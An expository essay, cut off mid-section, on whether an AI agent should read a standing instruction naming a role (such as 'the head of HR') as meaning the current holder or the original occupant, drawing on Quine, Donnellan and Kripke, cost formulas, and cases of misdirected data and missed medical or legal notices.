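# Role or occupant: the unequal costs of an AI agent's misreading, and how sure it should be before acting

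## What are the two ways to misread an instruction that names a role?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts on a person's behalf by doing things like sending mail, keeping a calendar and filing documents. The person who instructs the agent, and for whom it acts, is its principal. Principals often give standing instructions, which the agent carries out repeatedly or at a later date without hearing from the principal again. These instructions often name the recipient by role, such as the landlord, the treasurer or the head of human resources. If someone new takes over the role after the instruction is given but before the agent acts, the agent has to work out whether the instruction applies to the new holder or the old one.

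### Amina's two instructions

In January, when Joan was head of HR, Amina told her agent to send the head of HR the monthly headcount sheet, which lists how many people work in each team, and to keep the head of HR posted on Amina's medical treatment. In June, Joan left the company and Omar took over. A handover is a change from one holder of a role to the next; here, Joan is the former holder and Omar is the successor. At the end of June, the agent has a new sheet and a note about Amina's latest hospital visit, and each could go to Joan or Omar.

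An instruction has role intent if the principal meant whoever holds the role when the agent acts, and occupant intent if the principal meant the person who held the role when the instruction was given. The June sheet goes to Omar under role intent and to Joan under occupant intent.

Amina used the phrase "the head of HR" in both instructions, but most people would guess that she meant, or at least might have meant, different things by it. The agent's five months of deliveries without a complaint don't support one reading over the other, because both readings led to Joan from January to May.

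### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers of language studied this ambiguity long before there were AI agents. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Quine (1956) observed that "I want a sloop" can mean that the speaker wants a certain sloop, or only that the speaker wants to have one, no matter which. In another of his examples, Witold wishes for a president, which can mean that he has a candidate or only that he wishes his country had that form of government. Quine called the first sense relational and the second notional. Romance languages, he pointed out, can mark the difference by the mood of a verb, but Amina's English does not. Today the relational sense is usually called *de re* (about the thing) and the notional sense *de dicto* (about what is said). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces these terms through Quine's ambiguity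 and warns that the distinction "has meant different things to different people".

Occupant intent is a *de re* reading, in which Amina wants a particular person, Joan, to have the notes. Role intent is a *de dicto* reading, in which Amina wants whoever is head of HR each month to have the sheet.

Quine also showed that the two readings differ in whether one description of a person can replace another. His character Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired, respected member of the community at the beach, whom he would never suspect. Ralph does not know that both are the same man, Ortcutt. In a report of Ralph's notional belief, "the man seen at the beach" cannot replace "the man in the brown hat", even though both phrases refer to Ortcutt. A relational belief about Ortcutt, by contrast, is about him however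 he is described.

The same rule applies to Amina's agent. Under occupant intent, the agent may replace "the head of HR" with "Joan", and the instruction still concerns Joan after she leaves the post. Under role intent, that replacement is already a mistake in January, although it makes no visible difference until June. An agent that looked up the head of HR once, saved Joan's address and has used it ever since has in effect adopted occupant intent without anyone choosing it. One that checks the staff directory every month has adopted role intent, also without anyone choosing it.

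Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, moved the question from beliefs and wishes to how a speaker uses a phrase. Someone who finds Smith's horribly murdered body may say "Smith's murderer is insane" and mean whoever did it. Donnellan called this the attributive use. Someone who says the same sentence at Jones's trial for the murder, after watching him behave oddly in the dock, may mean Jones, and the remark is still about Jones even if he turns out to be innocent. This is the referential use, in which the description serves only to point someone out and a name would have done as well.

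Orders divide in the same way. Take "Bring me the book on the table". If the speaker has a particular book in mind and it is lying beside the table, the helper can fetch it and ask whether it is the right one. But if the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on an antique table where nothing should lie, and the table is bare, the order cannot be obeyed because there is no book to fetch. Role intent resembles the attributive use, and occupant intent resembles the referential one. This suggests a rough test for Amina's instructions. If she could have said "Joan" in January without losing any of her meaning, she probably meant the occupant.

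Amina knew that Joan was head of HR, but that doesn't settle the test, because she could have known it without having Joan in mind when she gave the instruction. In Donnellan's example, everyone in the courtroom may believe that Jones committed the murder, and a speaker may still call the murderer insane purely because of how the killing was done. If the real murderer is another man, and he is insane, the speaker was right. Donnellan does grant a presumption that a description is referential when speaker and audience would both pick out the same person. That presumption looks weak for roles in a company, since nearly everybody knows who heads HR and people still talk about the role.

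Another of his cases shows how role intent applies to a successor. In 1960 someone predicts that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 will be a conservative. The phrase turns out to denote Barry Goldwater, but the speaker, who had no idea who would be nominated, was not talking about Goldwater. If Amina's instruction had role intent, it applies to Omar in the same way, even though she may never have heard of him in January.

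Donnellan held that the speaker's intentions on each occasion determine which use a description has. He thought that neither the grammar nor the meaning of the words was ambiguous, but admitted that he had only intuitions to support this.

Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied by distinguishing a phrase's semantic referent, which is what the words denote, from the speaker's referent. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan* quotes his definition of the speaker's referent as the object the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. On this view, when a speaker misdescribes someone, the description keeps its usual sense and denotes something else, or nothing, even though the speaker meant that person.

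Amina's description was accurate in January, when Joan was head of HR. The words referred to Joan, and if Amina had anyone in particular in mind, it was Joan too. Under occupant intent, the words and Amina's meaning diverge only in June, because of a personnel decision in which she may have had no part. From then on, an agent that takes the words at face value and checks the directory will write to Omar, who fits the description but isn't the person Amina meant.

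Leth (2020), in *Speaker’s Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are always concerned with what the speaker meant and that semantic reference plays no part in the exchange. That seems right for an agent acting for Amina, but the agent can't observe her intention directly. It has to infer it from the instruction, her mail, the staff directory and whatever else she has given it access to. Smit (2018), in *Speaker’s reference, semantic reference and public reference*, uses the term "public reference" for the object that the cues available at the time of the utterance indicate the speaker meant. An agent can also use later cues, such as a message in which Omar asks where the sheet is. Even so, the best reading of all the cues can be wrong about what Amina meant.

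Amina may also not have decided which she meant. While Joan held the post, "Joan" and "whoever runs HR" referred to the same person, so Amina had no reason to choose between them. In that case, the closest thing to a right reading is probably the answer she would give if the agent asked her now.

### Why the treatment notes are hard to classify

The sheet is the easy case, because the head of HR needs it for work and Joan, who has left, does not. If Amina had said "Joan" in January, she would almost certainly have meant something different.

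The same test gives no clear result for the treatment notes. Amina may have confided in Joan, a colleague she had known for years, and used the job title out of habit or because the agent's address book listed Joan that way. Then the notes are for Joan, and her departure changes only the address. Or Amina may need the HR office to arrange her sick leave, find cover and keep her pay right while she is away. Then the notes are for whoever can do those things, which since June means Omar. Amina's single sentence in January fits both readings, and so does the subject matter, because people tell friends about their illnesses and also have to tell their employers.

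Both stories may be partly true. The dates of the next hospital stay could be meant for the office, while the account of how she is bearing up could be meant for Joan. The agent received one instruction for both, and it now has to decide about each note it sends.

### The two errors and their harms

The agent can misread the instruction in two ways. It can mistake occupant intent for role intent, and write to Omar when Amina meant Joan. Or it can mistake role intent for occupant intent, and keep writing to Joan when Amina meant whoever holds the post. Either way, the wrong person may receive the message and the intended reader may not.

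| Error | The wrong person may receive something | The right person may not |
|---|---|---|
| Taking occupant intent for role intent | Omar reads treatment notes that Amina wrote for Joan | Joan hears no more about her friend's treatment |
| Taking role intent for occupant intent | Joan, who now works elsewhere, gets the company's headcount sheet | Omar lacks the sheet, or does not learn that Amina needs leave |

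The harms in a row can occur separately. An agent that grows doubtful in June and stops sending leaks nothing to Joan, but Omar still has no sheet. An agent that copies both people on everything keeps the right person informed but guarantees that the wrong one reads the message. The harms also differ in whether they can be undone, since Omar can ask for a missing sheet and have it within the hour, but he cannot unlearn a diagnosis.

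### Why accuracy is a poor measure

An early test of language models shows what we miss if we judge an agent only by how often it picks the right reading. For *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2023) built sentences in which a time phrase makes a role ambiguous. "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" could refer to Benedict, who held office in 2010, or to the pope at the time the sentence is uttered (Francis, when they wrote). The prompt contained the facts needed to rule out one reading, such as that a person's native language does not change. Half of the items called for the *de dicto* reading, which picks out the holder at the time the sentence mentions, and half for the *de re* reading, which picks out the holder at the time of speaking. Amina's instruction has the same structure, but its time phrase ("monthly") points forward,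 so the *de dicto* holder is whoever is in office at each sending, and the *de re* holder is Joan.

When OpenAI's GPT-4 had to answer without reasoning first, it got about 60 per cent of the items right, including every *de dicto* item but only a fifth of the *de re* ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised the total to 83 per cent, and nearly all the remaining errors were still in *de re* items. In one of them, the model rejected the correct person because she had not held the office at the date in the sentence, which the *de re* reading does not require. An agent that reasons this way about Amina's notes will strike Joan off because she is no longer head of HR. The scores matter here only for their lopsided pattern, since GPT-4 is long out of date and they are no guide to present systems.

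Suppose an agent with this habit handles 100 messages, half meant for Omar and half for Joan. It sends Omar all 50 of his messages, but also 40 of Joan's. A second agent with the opposite habit also makes 40 errors, all of them failures to send Omar messages he should have. Both agents are right 60 per cent of the time. If a message wrongly sent to Omar does ten times the harm of one wrongly kept from him (an invented ratio), the first agent does ten times the harm of the second. If the ratio is reversed, the second agent does ten times the harm of the first.

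A useful standard therefore has to take in what each error costs as well as how likely it is. Four quantities are enough to state one:

- *q* is the agent's probability that role intent is the right reading. If role intent and occupant intent are the only candidates, the probability of occupant intent is whatever remains.
- *D* is the loss when material meant for the former holder goes to the successor, as when Omar reads the notes that were for Joan.
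- *W* is the loss when the agent withholds from the successor material meant for whoever holds the role, as when Omar never learns that Amina needs leave.
- *k* is the total cost of asking for confirmation, that is, for an answer the agent obtains from a person before it acts. It includes the delay.

Together, *D*, *W* and *k* determine the action threshold, the lowest *q* at which the agent should send to the successor without confirmation. All three vary from one message to the next, even under a single instruction. For the headcount sheet, *D* is close to zero because Omar may see those figures anyway. For the treatment notes, *D* and *W* can both be large. Amina could clear up the doubt in one line, but if she is in hospital her reply may take days, and *k* has to include that delay.

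## What harm follows when private material goes to the successor?

Suppose Amina meant Joan. Her agent reads the instruction as role intent, finds Omar in the staff directory and sends him the June note. The note gives her diagnosis, describes the side effects of a new drug and mentions that her sister is having tests for the same condition. *D*, the loss from this mistake, depends largely on what Omar does after reading the note.

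### After Omar opens the note

Omar has probably done nothing wrong. The message came from Amina's account and dealt with a subject that HR departments routinely handle, so he may well take it as formal notice of a health problem and start the usual procedure. That could mean opening a file, referring Amina to the company's doctor and warning her manager to expect absences, and he may do all of it out of kindness. But Amina may have been waiting for a second opinion before telling her employer, and now she can't choose when the company finds out or who tells it.

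The harm Omar does without noticing could matter more. If he later helps decide who leads a project or who loses their job in a reorganisation, he will know something about Amina that he doesn't know about the other candidates. He can try to ignore it, but neither he nor Amina will ever be sure that he succeeded.

The note's contents can also spread. Omar tells Amina's manager, who has to plan cover, and the manager tells the two people who will provide it. At each step, people know less about how private Amina wanted this to be.

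Amina may not know that her note went to Joan's successor. The message didn't bounce, and the agent's log shows a delivery to the head of HR, just as she asked. Only Joan might notice that the note never came, and she may just think that Amina doesn't feel like writing.

Organisations can also be slow to spot their own mistakes. In Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, the Office of the Data Protection Authority (ODPA) regulates data protection and publishes quarterly figures on breaches. Its *Increase in high-risk personal data breaches reported in third quarter of 2025* (2025) says that most organisations that reported a breach in those months had heard of it from a customer or another outsider. In the next quarter, employees usually noticed first, according to the ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. Even organisations that know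 about a breach may not tell the people affected. The BBC's *Medical data 'shared without clear permission'* (2025) reports that nobody told them in more than half of the high-risk cases from the first three months of 2025. Those organisations at least knew that something had gone wrong, whereas Amina's agent does not.

### What recall, deletion and confidentiality can undo

Some mail services hold an outgoing message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and some workplace systems let the sender remove a message from a colleague's mailbox later. Both help a person who notices the wrong name just after pressing send. They help less here because the agent meant to choose Omar. He may have read the note weeks before Amina or Joan works out what happened. Recalling it then removes only one copy and probably makes him wonder why it was recalled.

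Guernsey's Revenue Service required staff to send personal data through a secure platform, but someone used ordinary email, and details of people who owed money to the island's health committee went to a wrong address. The ODPA reprimanded the service, as the BBC's *Revenue Service reprimanded for data breach* reported. If a platform sends only a link, the sender can block access to the document before anyone opens it. After that, the platform has the same limits as email.

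Amina can also ask Omar to delete the note. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people a right to have some records erased, with exceptions. If Omar agrees, the note won't turn up in a search of the HR files next year, and his successor won't inherit it. That is useful because courts have had to rule on who may open a former employee's mailbox. But if he has already copied the diagnosis into a file or told her manager, deleting the email won't undo that, and backups may keep the text for months.

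No request can make Omar forget what he remembers. A case in the ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026) had the same difficulty, though no email was involved. A medical professional took a phone call during an examination without leaving the room, so the patient and others heard another person's identifying details and health information. The healthcare provider reminded the doctor of the rules and added the lesson to a session for all its doctors, and the regulator advised yearly training. These measures could help prevent another breach, but they could not make the people in the room forget what they had heard.

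Duties of confidentiality are more useful, because they govern what Omar does with what he knows. His contract and the company's policies presumably forbid gossip about staff illnesses, and English law imposes a duty of confidence on someone who receives information knowing that it is confidential. These duties make the note less likely to spread and give Amina grounds for complaint if it does. They protect her much less at the reorganisation meeting, because nobody can see which facts influenced his vote. They also allow him to tell colleagues who need to know, and since he hasn't heard Amina's wishes, he will follow the company's procedures in deciding who those colleagues are.

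### How the recipient changes while the label stays the same

Omar could reply that Amina told her agent to inform the head of HR, and he is the head of HR. Her illness also wasn't a secret, since Joan already knew about it. To explain what went wrong, we need an account of privacy that covers more than secrecy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes privacy as contextual integrity, meaning that information flows in ways that fit the context it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem keeps their privacy unless the doctor tells the patient's employer. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) sets out five parameters that describe any such flow: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information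 passes, for example in confidence or because a law requires it. A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five parameters conform to the norms of the context.

If Amina was confiding in a friend, the handover changes two of the five.

| Parameter | January | End of June |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Amina | Amina |
| Sender | Amina, through her agent | Amina, through her agent |
| Recipient | Joan, head of HR | Omar, head of HR |
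| Type of information | News of her treatment | News of her treatment |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to a friend | None that Amina and Omar share |

An agent that records the recipient only as "head of HR" has the same entry for both dates in the recipient row, and probably nothing in the last row, because Amina never mentioned the friendship.

*Privacy Conductor* describes a system that partly allows for this. A gate between a language model and an organisation's documents applies fixed rules about who may see what. Each document lists permitted roles, such as "Doctor", rather than named people. For some records, including clinical and employment records, the person asking must also have an authorised relationship with the person the record concerns. Thornton and colleagues checked the gate on an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents. In 367 of the 2,520 pairings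 of a person with a document, the person had the right role but no such relationship, and the policy refused access. In 235 pairings, the person had both. The proportions reflect how the researchers built the clinic, but the rule would stop a newly arrived doctor from reading every chart in the building.

The gate might not stop Omar. A company would probably give a new head of HR all of Joan's working relationships on his first day, including responsibility for Amina. He should have her sick-leave record but not what she told Joan in confidence, and the gate has no entry for friendship. The design does helpfully treat the same person acting in another capacity as a different party. On that view, if Amina wrote to Joan as a friend, the notes never went to the head of HR, even in January.

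The agent can't use contextual integrity to work out which story is true because, as Thornton and colleagues point out, the framework compares a flow of information with a norm that someone else has to supply. If Amina was keeping HR informed so that it could arrange her leave, she shared the note because the office needed to know. Omar meets that condition as well as Joan did, so withholding the note from him would violate the norm. A verified connection doesn't settle the matter either. In response to the case behind the BBC's headline about medical data, the ODPA stressed that sharing someone's information needs proper authorisation even when a verified family member is involved.

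### How often messages reach the wrong person

Regulators count misdirected messages, but their counts don't separate out those sent to a successor. In Guernsey, email to an incorrect recipient was the most common type of reported breach in the first half of 2025 and in each quarter from October 2025 to June 2026. The counts are small and self-reported. The ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* (2026) reports 65 breaches of all kinds for January to March 2026. For the same quarter, Bailiwick Express' *Dramatic drop in high risk data breaches at start of 2026* (2026) reports that loss of confidentiality was the most common potential harm, with 40 mentions, and that staff or volunteers were the people affected in 15 cases.

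The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), deals with far more. Misdirected email was the most common kind of incident reported to it between October and December 2024, at 21 per cent of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). The ICO's *Performance overview* lists 17,431 reported breaches in 2025/26, up from 12,412 the year before. If misdirected emails were still about a fifth of the total, there were around 3,500 that year, but the share may have changed.

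Some of these breaches involve employees' own data, which is closer to Amina's case. According to SC Media UK's *Employee data breaches escalate in the UK, report finds*, the law firm Nockolds counted 3,872 such breaches reported to the ICO in 2025, of which 2,304 did not involve a cyber-attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Employee Data Breaches Surge to Seven-Year High* lists lost laptops, papers left on trains, and post or email sent to the wrong person as examples of non-cyber breaches.

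The American telecoms company Verizon compiles breach records from police forces, insurers and security firms around the world for its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. The *2026 DBIR* (2026) classes 1,757 incidents as mistakes by an organisation's own people. In 1,750 of them, an unauthorised person definitely obtained the data, and 98 per cent of those breaches exposed personal data. Misdelivery, meaning data that reached the wrong recipient, was among the most common mistakes, along with lost items and data stores left open on the internet. In healthcare, it headed the list of common errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

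Those totals don't show that nearly every slip ends in disclosure, because if someone catches an email before anybody reads it, the case is unlikely to reach Verizon's files. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the share of breaches caused by mistakes fell from 25 per cent in the 2024 edition to 8 per cent in the 2026 edition. This share could have fallen without anyone becoming more careful, because the share of breaches in which attackers broke into systems rose from 36 to 61 per cent over the same period.

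All these figures cover wrong recipients of every kind, most of whom probably had nothing to do with a handover. They show that misdirected messages are common and that the usual harm is a loss of confidentiality, but not how often a successor receives something meant for the former holder. They may even miss such cases, because the ICO's *Incident types* defines the relevant category as email containing personal data that goes to the wrong address, and Omar's address is the correct one for the head of HR. Anyone auditing the company's mail would see nothing odd. If the agent works for Amina personally, there may also be no organisation to file a report.

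### The Afghan data breach

The worst known outcomes of a careless email are far more serious than anything in Amina's case. In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, told Parliament in July 2025 that the official thought the file held about 150 names, but it held details of nearly 19,000 applicants. Part of it appeared on Facebook in August 2023.

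The Taliban had by then ruled Afghanistan for two years. The government obtained a court injunction that kept the British press from reporting the leak, and secretly began bringing some of the people on the list to Britain. The ICO's *Objective 1* (2026), a chapter of the regulator's annual report, says that thousands of people who needed extra support were at risk and calls the incident unacceptable. In January 2026, after this and other serious breaches, the government signed an agreement with the ICO, committing to new training for all civil servants and a yearly public statement on its data protection.

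How much harm the leak itself caused is still in dispute. A government-commissioned review concluded in 2025 that appearing in the file was unlikely, on its own, to make someone a target. But the families had already spent years in fear, and the secret relocations had cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

The official misjudged what was in the file, and other people then passed it on. He did not confuse a former holder with a successor, but an agent can make the same misjudgement if it attaches a whole folder of medical letters where Amina expected a two-line update. The case also shows what remedies remain in extreme cases. The injunction could restrain newspapers but could not take the names off anyone's phone, so the government moved people out of danger.

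### When the harm is small

A private message in the wrong inbox may do less harm than that example suggests. John Edwards, as Information Commissioner, came close to treating every such message as a serious injury. ITPro's *You must do better* quotes him as saying that a breach is "not just an admin error", and he argued that many organisations fail to appreciate the harm they cause. Slaughter and May's *You've been warned* (2025) holds that breaches without a cyber-attack, about three-quarters of those reported to the ICO in early 2025, are often more harmful to individuals. However, its example is the Afghan spreadsheet, which is hardly typical.

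Regulators' classifications suggest that the harm varies widely. From January 2025 to June 2026 the ODPA received 342 reports and classed 65 of them, about one in five, as high-risk. In the latest quarter it decided that ten of 49 reports did not meet the threshold for a reportable breach. The ICO received more than 17,000 breach reports in 2025/26 and issued only eight fines under the UK's main data protection law, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The number of fines is weaker evidence because it reflects how the regulator responded rather than how much anyone suffered, but most of these cases were probably not disasters.

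A message that wrongly reaches Omar is also likely to do less harm than one that reaches most other people. As Joan's successor, he owes Amina the same duties Joan did, and he is used to keeping medical details private. Suppose he reads two lines, sees that the message was meant for a friend, deletes it and tells Amina. She is embarrassed for an afternoon, and Joan gets the news a day late. If he already manages Amina's sick leave, he may learn nothing new. In cases like these *D* is close to trivial, and an agent that treated every note as a potential catastrophe would be wrong about most of them.

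*D* rises from there mainly with the sensitivity of the text. A message saying that Thursday's physiotherapy has moved to Friday reveals very little. Thornton and colleagues put mental health, substance use, HIV and reproductive care in a separate tier from ordinary diagnoses and medication, and most people would probably agree. A single line can be enough to raise *D*, since a note that is mostly about dates may also mention a psychiatric admission.

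Omar's power over Amina weakens the reassurance that his duties provide. A stranger who received the note through a mistyped address would owe her less, but could not influence her pay or put her on a redundancy list, and Omar might do both. His position therefore makes gossip less likely but quiet misuse more harmful, and which effect is larger depends on what he is deciding that month. *D* is higher for the same note if the company is about to cut jobs.

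The note also reveals something about Amina's sister, who never instructed the agent and may not know that it exists. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to affect other people. Some of those people, like the sister, never use the assistant and are involved only because information about them passes through it. Amina could forgive the mistake only on her own behalf. The ICO's *Glossary of terms* counts the people affected by a breach in a similar way, including those whose data leaked but not those who received it by mistake. By that measure the June note affects two people, and a note about a family with an inherited illness could affect a dozen.

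Onward sharing is the hardest factor for the agent to estimate, because it depends on Omar's habits and on where his mail ends up. Several Guernsey breaches in late 2025 came from people using personal email accounts for work, and the ODPA warned that couples may share such accounts and that children may use the devices. A small chance of wide exposure can outweigh everything else in *D*. Suppose, on an invented scale, that Omar's reading the note does Amina 10 units of harm and that its spreading through the office would do her a further 500. If the chance of its spreading is one in fifty, the expected harm is 10 + 500/50 = 20. If the chance is one in ten, the expected harm is 60, and five-sixths of it comes from the note reaching people the agent never wrote to.

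## What harm follows when the role's work does not reach the new holder?

This time, Amina meant whoever holds the post. Her agent takes the instruction to mean Joan herself and keeps writing to her. On 1 July, Omar starts preparing for a budget meeting and finds he has no headcount sheet for June. He asks Amina for it, she forwards it after lunch the next day, and he finishes preparing a day late.

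Here *W*, the loss from withholding the sheet, is one day of Omar's time. The figures are as useful on Tuesday as on Monday, so the delay does him little other harm. His question also exposes the agent's mistake, and Amina can then correct the instruction before the July sheet goes out.

### How the loss grows until someone notices

The loss stayed small because each day without the sheet cost little and Omar noticed quickly. Let *c* be the cost of each day without the message, and *p* the chance on any given day that someone notices the gap and fills it. The average wait is then 1/*p* days, so on average

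*W* = *c*/*p*

If Omar has a one-in-two chance of noticing each day, the wait averages two days and *W* is 2*c*. If the chance is one in fifty, the wait averages fifty days and *W* is 50*c*, although each day of delay does no more harm than before.

A deadline adds a jump. Suppose that missing it costs a further *L* and that it falls *n* days from now. The chance that nobody has filled the gap by then is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives

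*W* = *c*/*p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ*L*

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the daily cost is 1 and that missing a deadline in ten days brings a loss of 200. If the chance of someone noticing each day is even, *W* is about 2.2, because someone will almost certainly notice in time. If the chance is one in fifty, *W* is about 213, nearly a hundred times larger, even though the message and the deadline are the same.

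Real losses seldom grow this evenly. Some level off, since hardly anyone will need the June sheet once Omar has July's. Others stay at zero for weeks and then climb, as they did at the American credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 Equifax received a warning about a flaw in software it used, and circulated the warning to its system administrators. But its list of recipients was out of date, and the people who should have installed the repair never got the warning, according to eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach*. Attackers obtained personal information about at least 145.5 million people from Equifax's systems that year, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

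The missing message did Equifax no harm for two months. Outsiders found the flaw on one of its servers on 10 March but took no data. On 13 May attackers began to extract personal records, and they continued for about 76 days, until staff noticed on 29 July. The stale list let the loss begin, but it wasn't the only cause. GAO also reports that a certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, which kept a monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic. This kept the formula's *p* low.

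### Why a missing message raises no alarm

Omar could ask for the headcount sheet because he knew it existed. Perhaps Joan had mentioned it in her handover notes, or the budget meeting had made the gap obvious. If nobody had told him about it, he would have had no reason to look.

The treatment notes are much easier to lose. Suppose Amina wants the HR office to arrange her leave. Omar doesn't know she is ill, so he has no reason to ask why he hasn't heard from her. Amina thinks he does know, because the agent's log shows that it delivered every note, and she may take his silence for tact. Joan, who gets the notes instead, thinks Amina is keeping in touch as a friend. None of them has reason to suspect a mistake, so *p* stays close to zero until Amina fails to turn up for work.

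Doctors' surgeries have the same difficulty with blood tests. *Routine failures in the process for blood testing*, a study of UK general practices, found in its interviews that no practice had a way to detect whether a particular result had come back from the laboratory or reached the patient. Staff often discovered that a result was missing only when the patient rang to ask for it. One doctor said that if the patient doesn't call, "we may never know that they didn't get the result".

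A doctor who takes over a patient may not know that anyone ordered a test, though the patient can at least remember having blood taken. In *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, Roy, Poon and colleagues (2005) studied this problem in patients who leave hospital and return to the care of their own doctors. They followed 2,644 consecutive patients discharged from two academic hospitals between February and June 2004. For 1,095 (41 per cent), at least one result came back after they had left.

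A physician reviewed the 2,033 such results and judged that 191 might call for action. The researchers asked the patients' hospital and primary care doctors about 155 of these and received answers about 105. In 65 cases, the doctor had not known about the result. The doctors agreed that 24 of those 65 results called for action and that eight needed it urgently.

If those answers are typical of all 191 results, about 15 of the 2,033 late results (fewer than one in a hundred) were both urgent and unknown to the doctor. Most of the others could probably have been lost without harming anyone. Roy and colleagues could not determine whether any patient suffered because a doctor was unaware of a result. Their survey may have prevented some harm by alerting doctors to results they didn't know about.

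A larger sample also suggests that few late results matter. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, a review of the research, describes a study by El-Kareh and colleagues of 77,349 hospital microbiology results. Eleven per cent of the positive cultures became final after the patient went home, and 4.2 per cent of those were clinically important and still unaddressed when the patient left.

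A single missed test result can be serious. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* begins with a child who reported pain on urinating the night before going home. A junior doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture showed a heavy growth of *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with urosepsis, a life-threatening reaction to a urinary infection, and needed intensive care before recovering fully.

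The researchers found that the hospital's staff took 8.4 days on average to mark such a result as done, with department averages ranging from 0.4 to 44 days. Doctors may read a result well before they mark it, so the true waits were probably shorter. But the child fell dangerously ill within days, so even an average wait could have been too long.

### Results sent to doctors who have left

After a hospital discharge, both doctors usually still have their jobs and can phone each other. Contact is harder when the former holder of a role has left. Every July, many trainee doctors finish at American teaching clinics and leave their patients to other doctors. *Patient Panel Handoffs for New Interns in Internal Medicine Residency Continuity Clinics* estimates that more than a million patients change doctors this way each year, assuming that each of some 12,000 graduates has about 100 patients.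 Only 34 per cent of internal medicine programmes report having a system for these handovers.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delay in Diagnosis and Subsequent Suicide at a VISN 15 Medical Facility* (2019) follows one patient through several such departures at a medical centre for American veterans. In early summer 2016, the patient's doctor ordered two scans and resigned before the patient had them. Another doctor in the clinic looked at the results and ordered a neck scan. The radiologist reported masses that were probably cancer and coded the scan as abnormal.

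That code should have triggered automatic alerts to the doctor who had ordered the scan and to the patient's doctor of record. But for almost three months the clinic still listed the doctor who had resigned as the doctor of record, because it kept patients under a departed doctor's name until it had a replacement. When a new doctor took over in the autumn, the system did not redirect the old alerts.

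Early in 2017, a temporary doctor read the patient's file, noticed the scan and consulted a haematologist, who recommended a biopsy. The temporary doctor sent the surgeons a request that same day, which was the doctor's last at the centre. Three days later, the surgeons wrote back to ask whether the request was for a lymph node biopsy. By default, the system alerted only the requesting doctor, who had left. When no answer came, the surgeons closed the request.

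The scan alert and the surgeons' question failed to reach the right person for different reasons. The system addressed the alert to a role, the patient's doctor of record, but looked up the holder in a list that nobody had updated. It addressed the question to the person who had written the request. Amina's agent could fail in either way. Even if it correctly understands that her instruction refers to the role, it will still write to Joan if the staff directory lists her as head of HR.

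Nobody fully evaluated the patient's abnormal scan for almost 20 months. A cancer specialist told the inspectors that the chance of a cure might have been 70 to 80 per cent in mid-2016 and put it at 50 to 60 per cent two years later. The patient died by suicide soon after the diagnosis, and the inspectors left the circumstances of the death to a separate report.

Departures were only part of the cause. The doctor who ordered the neck scan seems to have been at work when the alert would have gone out. About a week after the scan, the patient wrote to ask for the result. A nurse passed the message on, and a doctor acknowledged it, but the inspectors found no sign that the doctor did anything more. Several people had noticed the gap, but none of them filled it, so *p* was low in this case.

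A successor can also put things right. In another case, the VA Office of Inspector General found that when someone tried to correct an order for a bone scan, a nurse who did not know the patient ended up listed as the person ordering it. The results showed that cancer might have spread to the bones, but no doctor received them until the patient's new primary care doctor became aware of them in April 2021. Omar might discover Amina's illness by reading Joan's files, but only if Joan put something about it there, and she probably didn't if she treated the notes as letters from a friend.

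### A deadline missed through a dead email address

*Barrette Outdoor Living, Inc. v. Iron World Manufacturing, LLC*, a 2020 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, shows how the whole loss can occur on a single day. Barrette had sued Iron World over a patent, and on 11 May 2020 the court allowed it to claim some of its legal fees if it filed by 1 June. Barrette's only lawyer on the court's record had left the law firm in March, and the electronic notice presumably went only to that lawyer's defunct email address.

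The lawyers running the case learned of the order on 5 June, when the other side sent them a copy of its latest filing. They filed the claim on 9 June, eight days late. Judge Stephanie Gallagher accepted that they had acted in good faith and that the delay did Iron World no meaningful harm. She still refused the claim, because a firm of that size should have had a way to replace a departing lawyer on the record.

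The missing notice did Barrette no harm for three weeks, but then Barrette lost the entire claim because of it. The amount lost was probably modest, since the judge added that the firm's rates were far above the court's guidelines and that she would likely have cut the award sharply. A plaintiff in *Martinez v. United States*, an earlier case the judge cited, lost much more. Her lawyer had changed his email address, and notices kept going to the old one despite his attempts to correct it. She missed the deadline for serving her complaint, the trial court dismissed her case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

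The law firm FMG Law cites a 2015 ruling, *Two-Way Media v. AT&T*, which held that a lawyer's complete lack of notice doesn't by itself excuse a late appeal.

HR offices have deadlines too. If Amina's sick pay depends on a form that Omar must submit by 15 July, the agent can't repair its mistake by telling him on the 16th. In that case, withholding can be as hard to undo as disclosure. The company may make an exception for Amina, but she has to ask, and the person who decides may be as strict as the judge in Maryland.

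### When the agent sends the sheet to Joan

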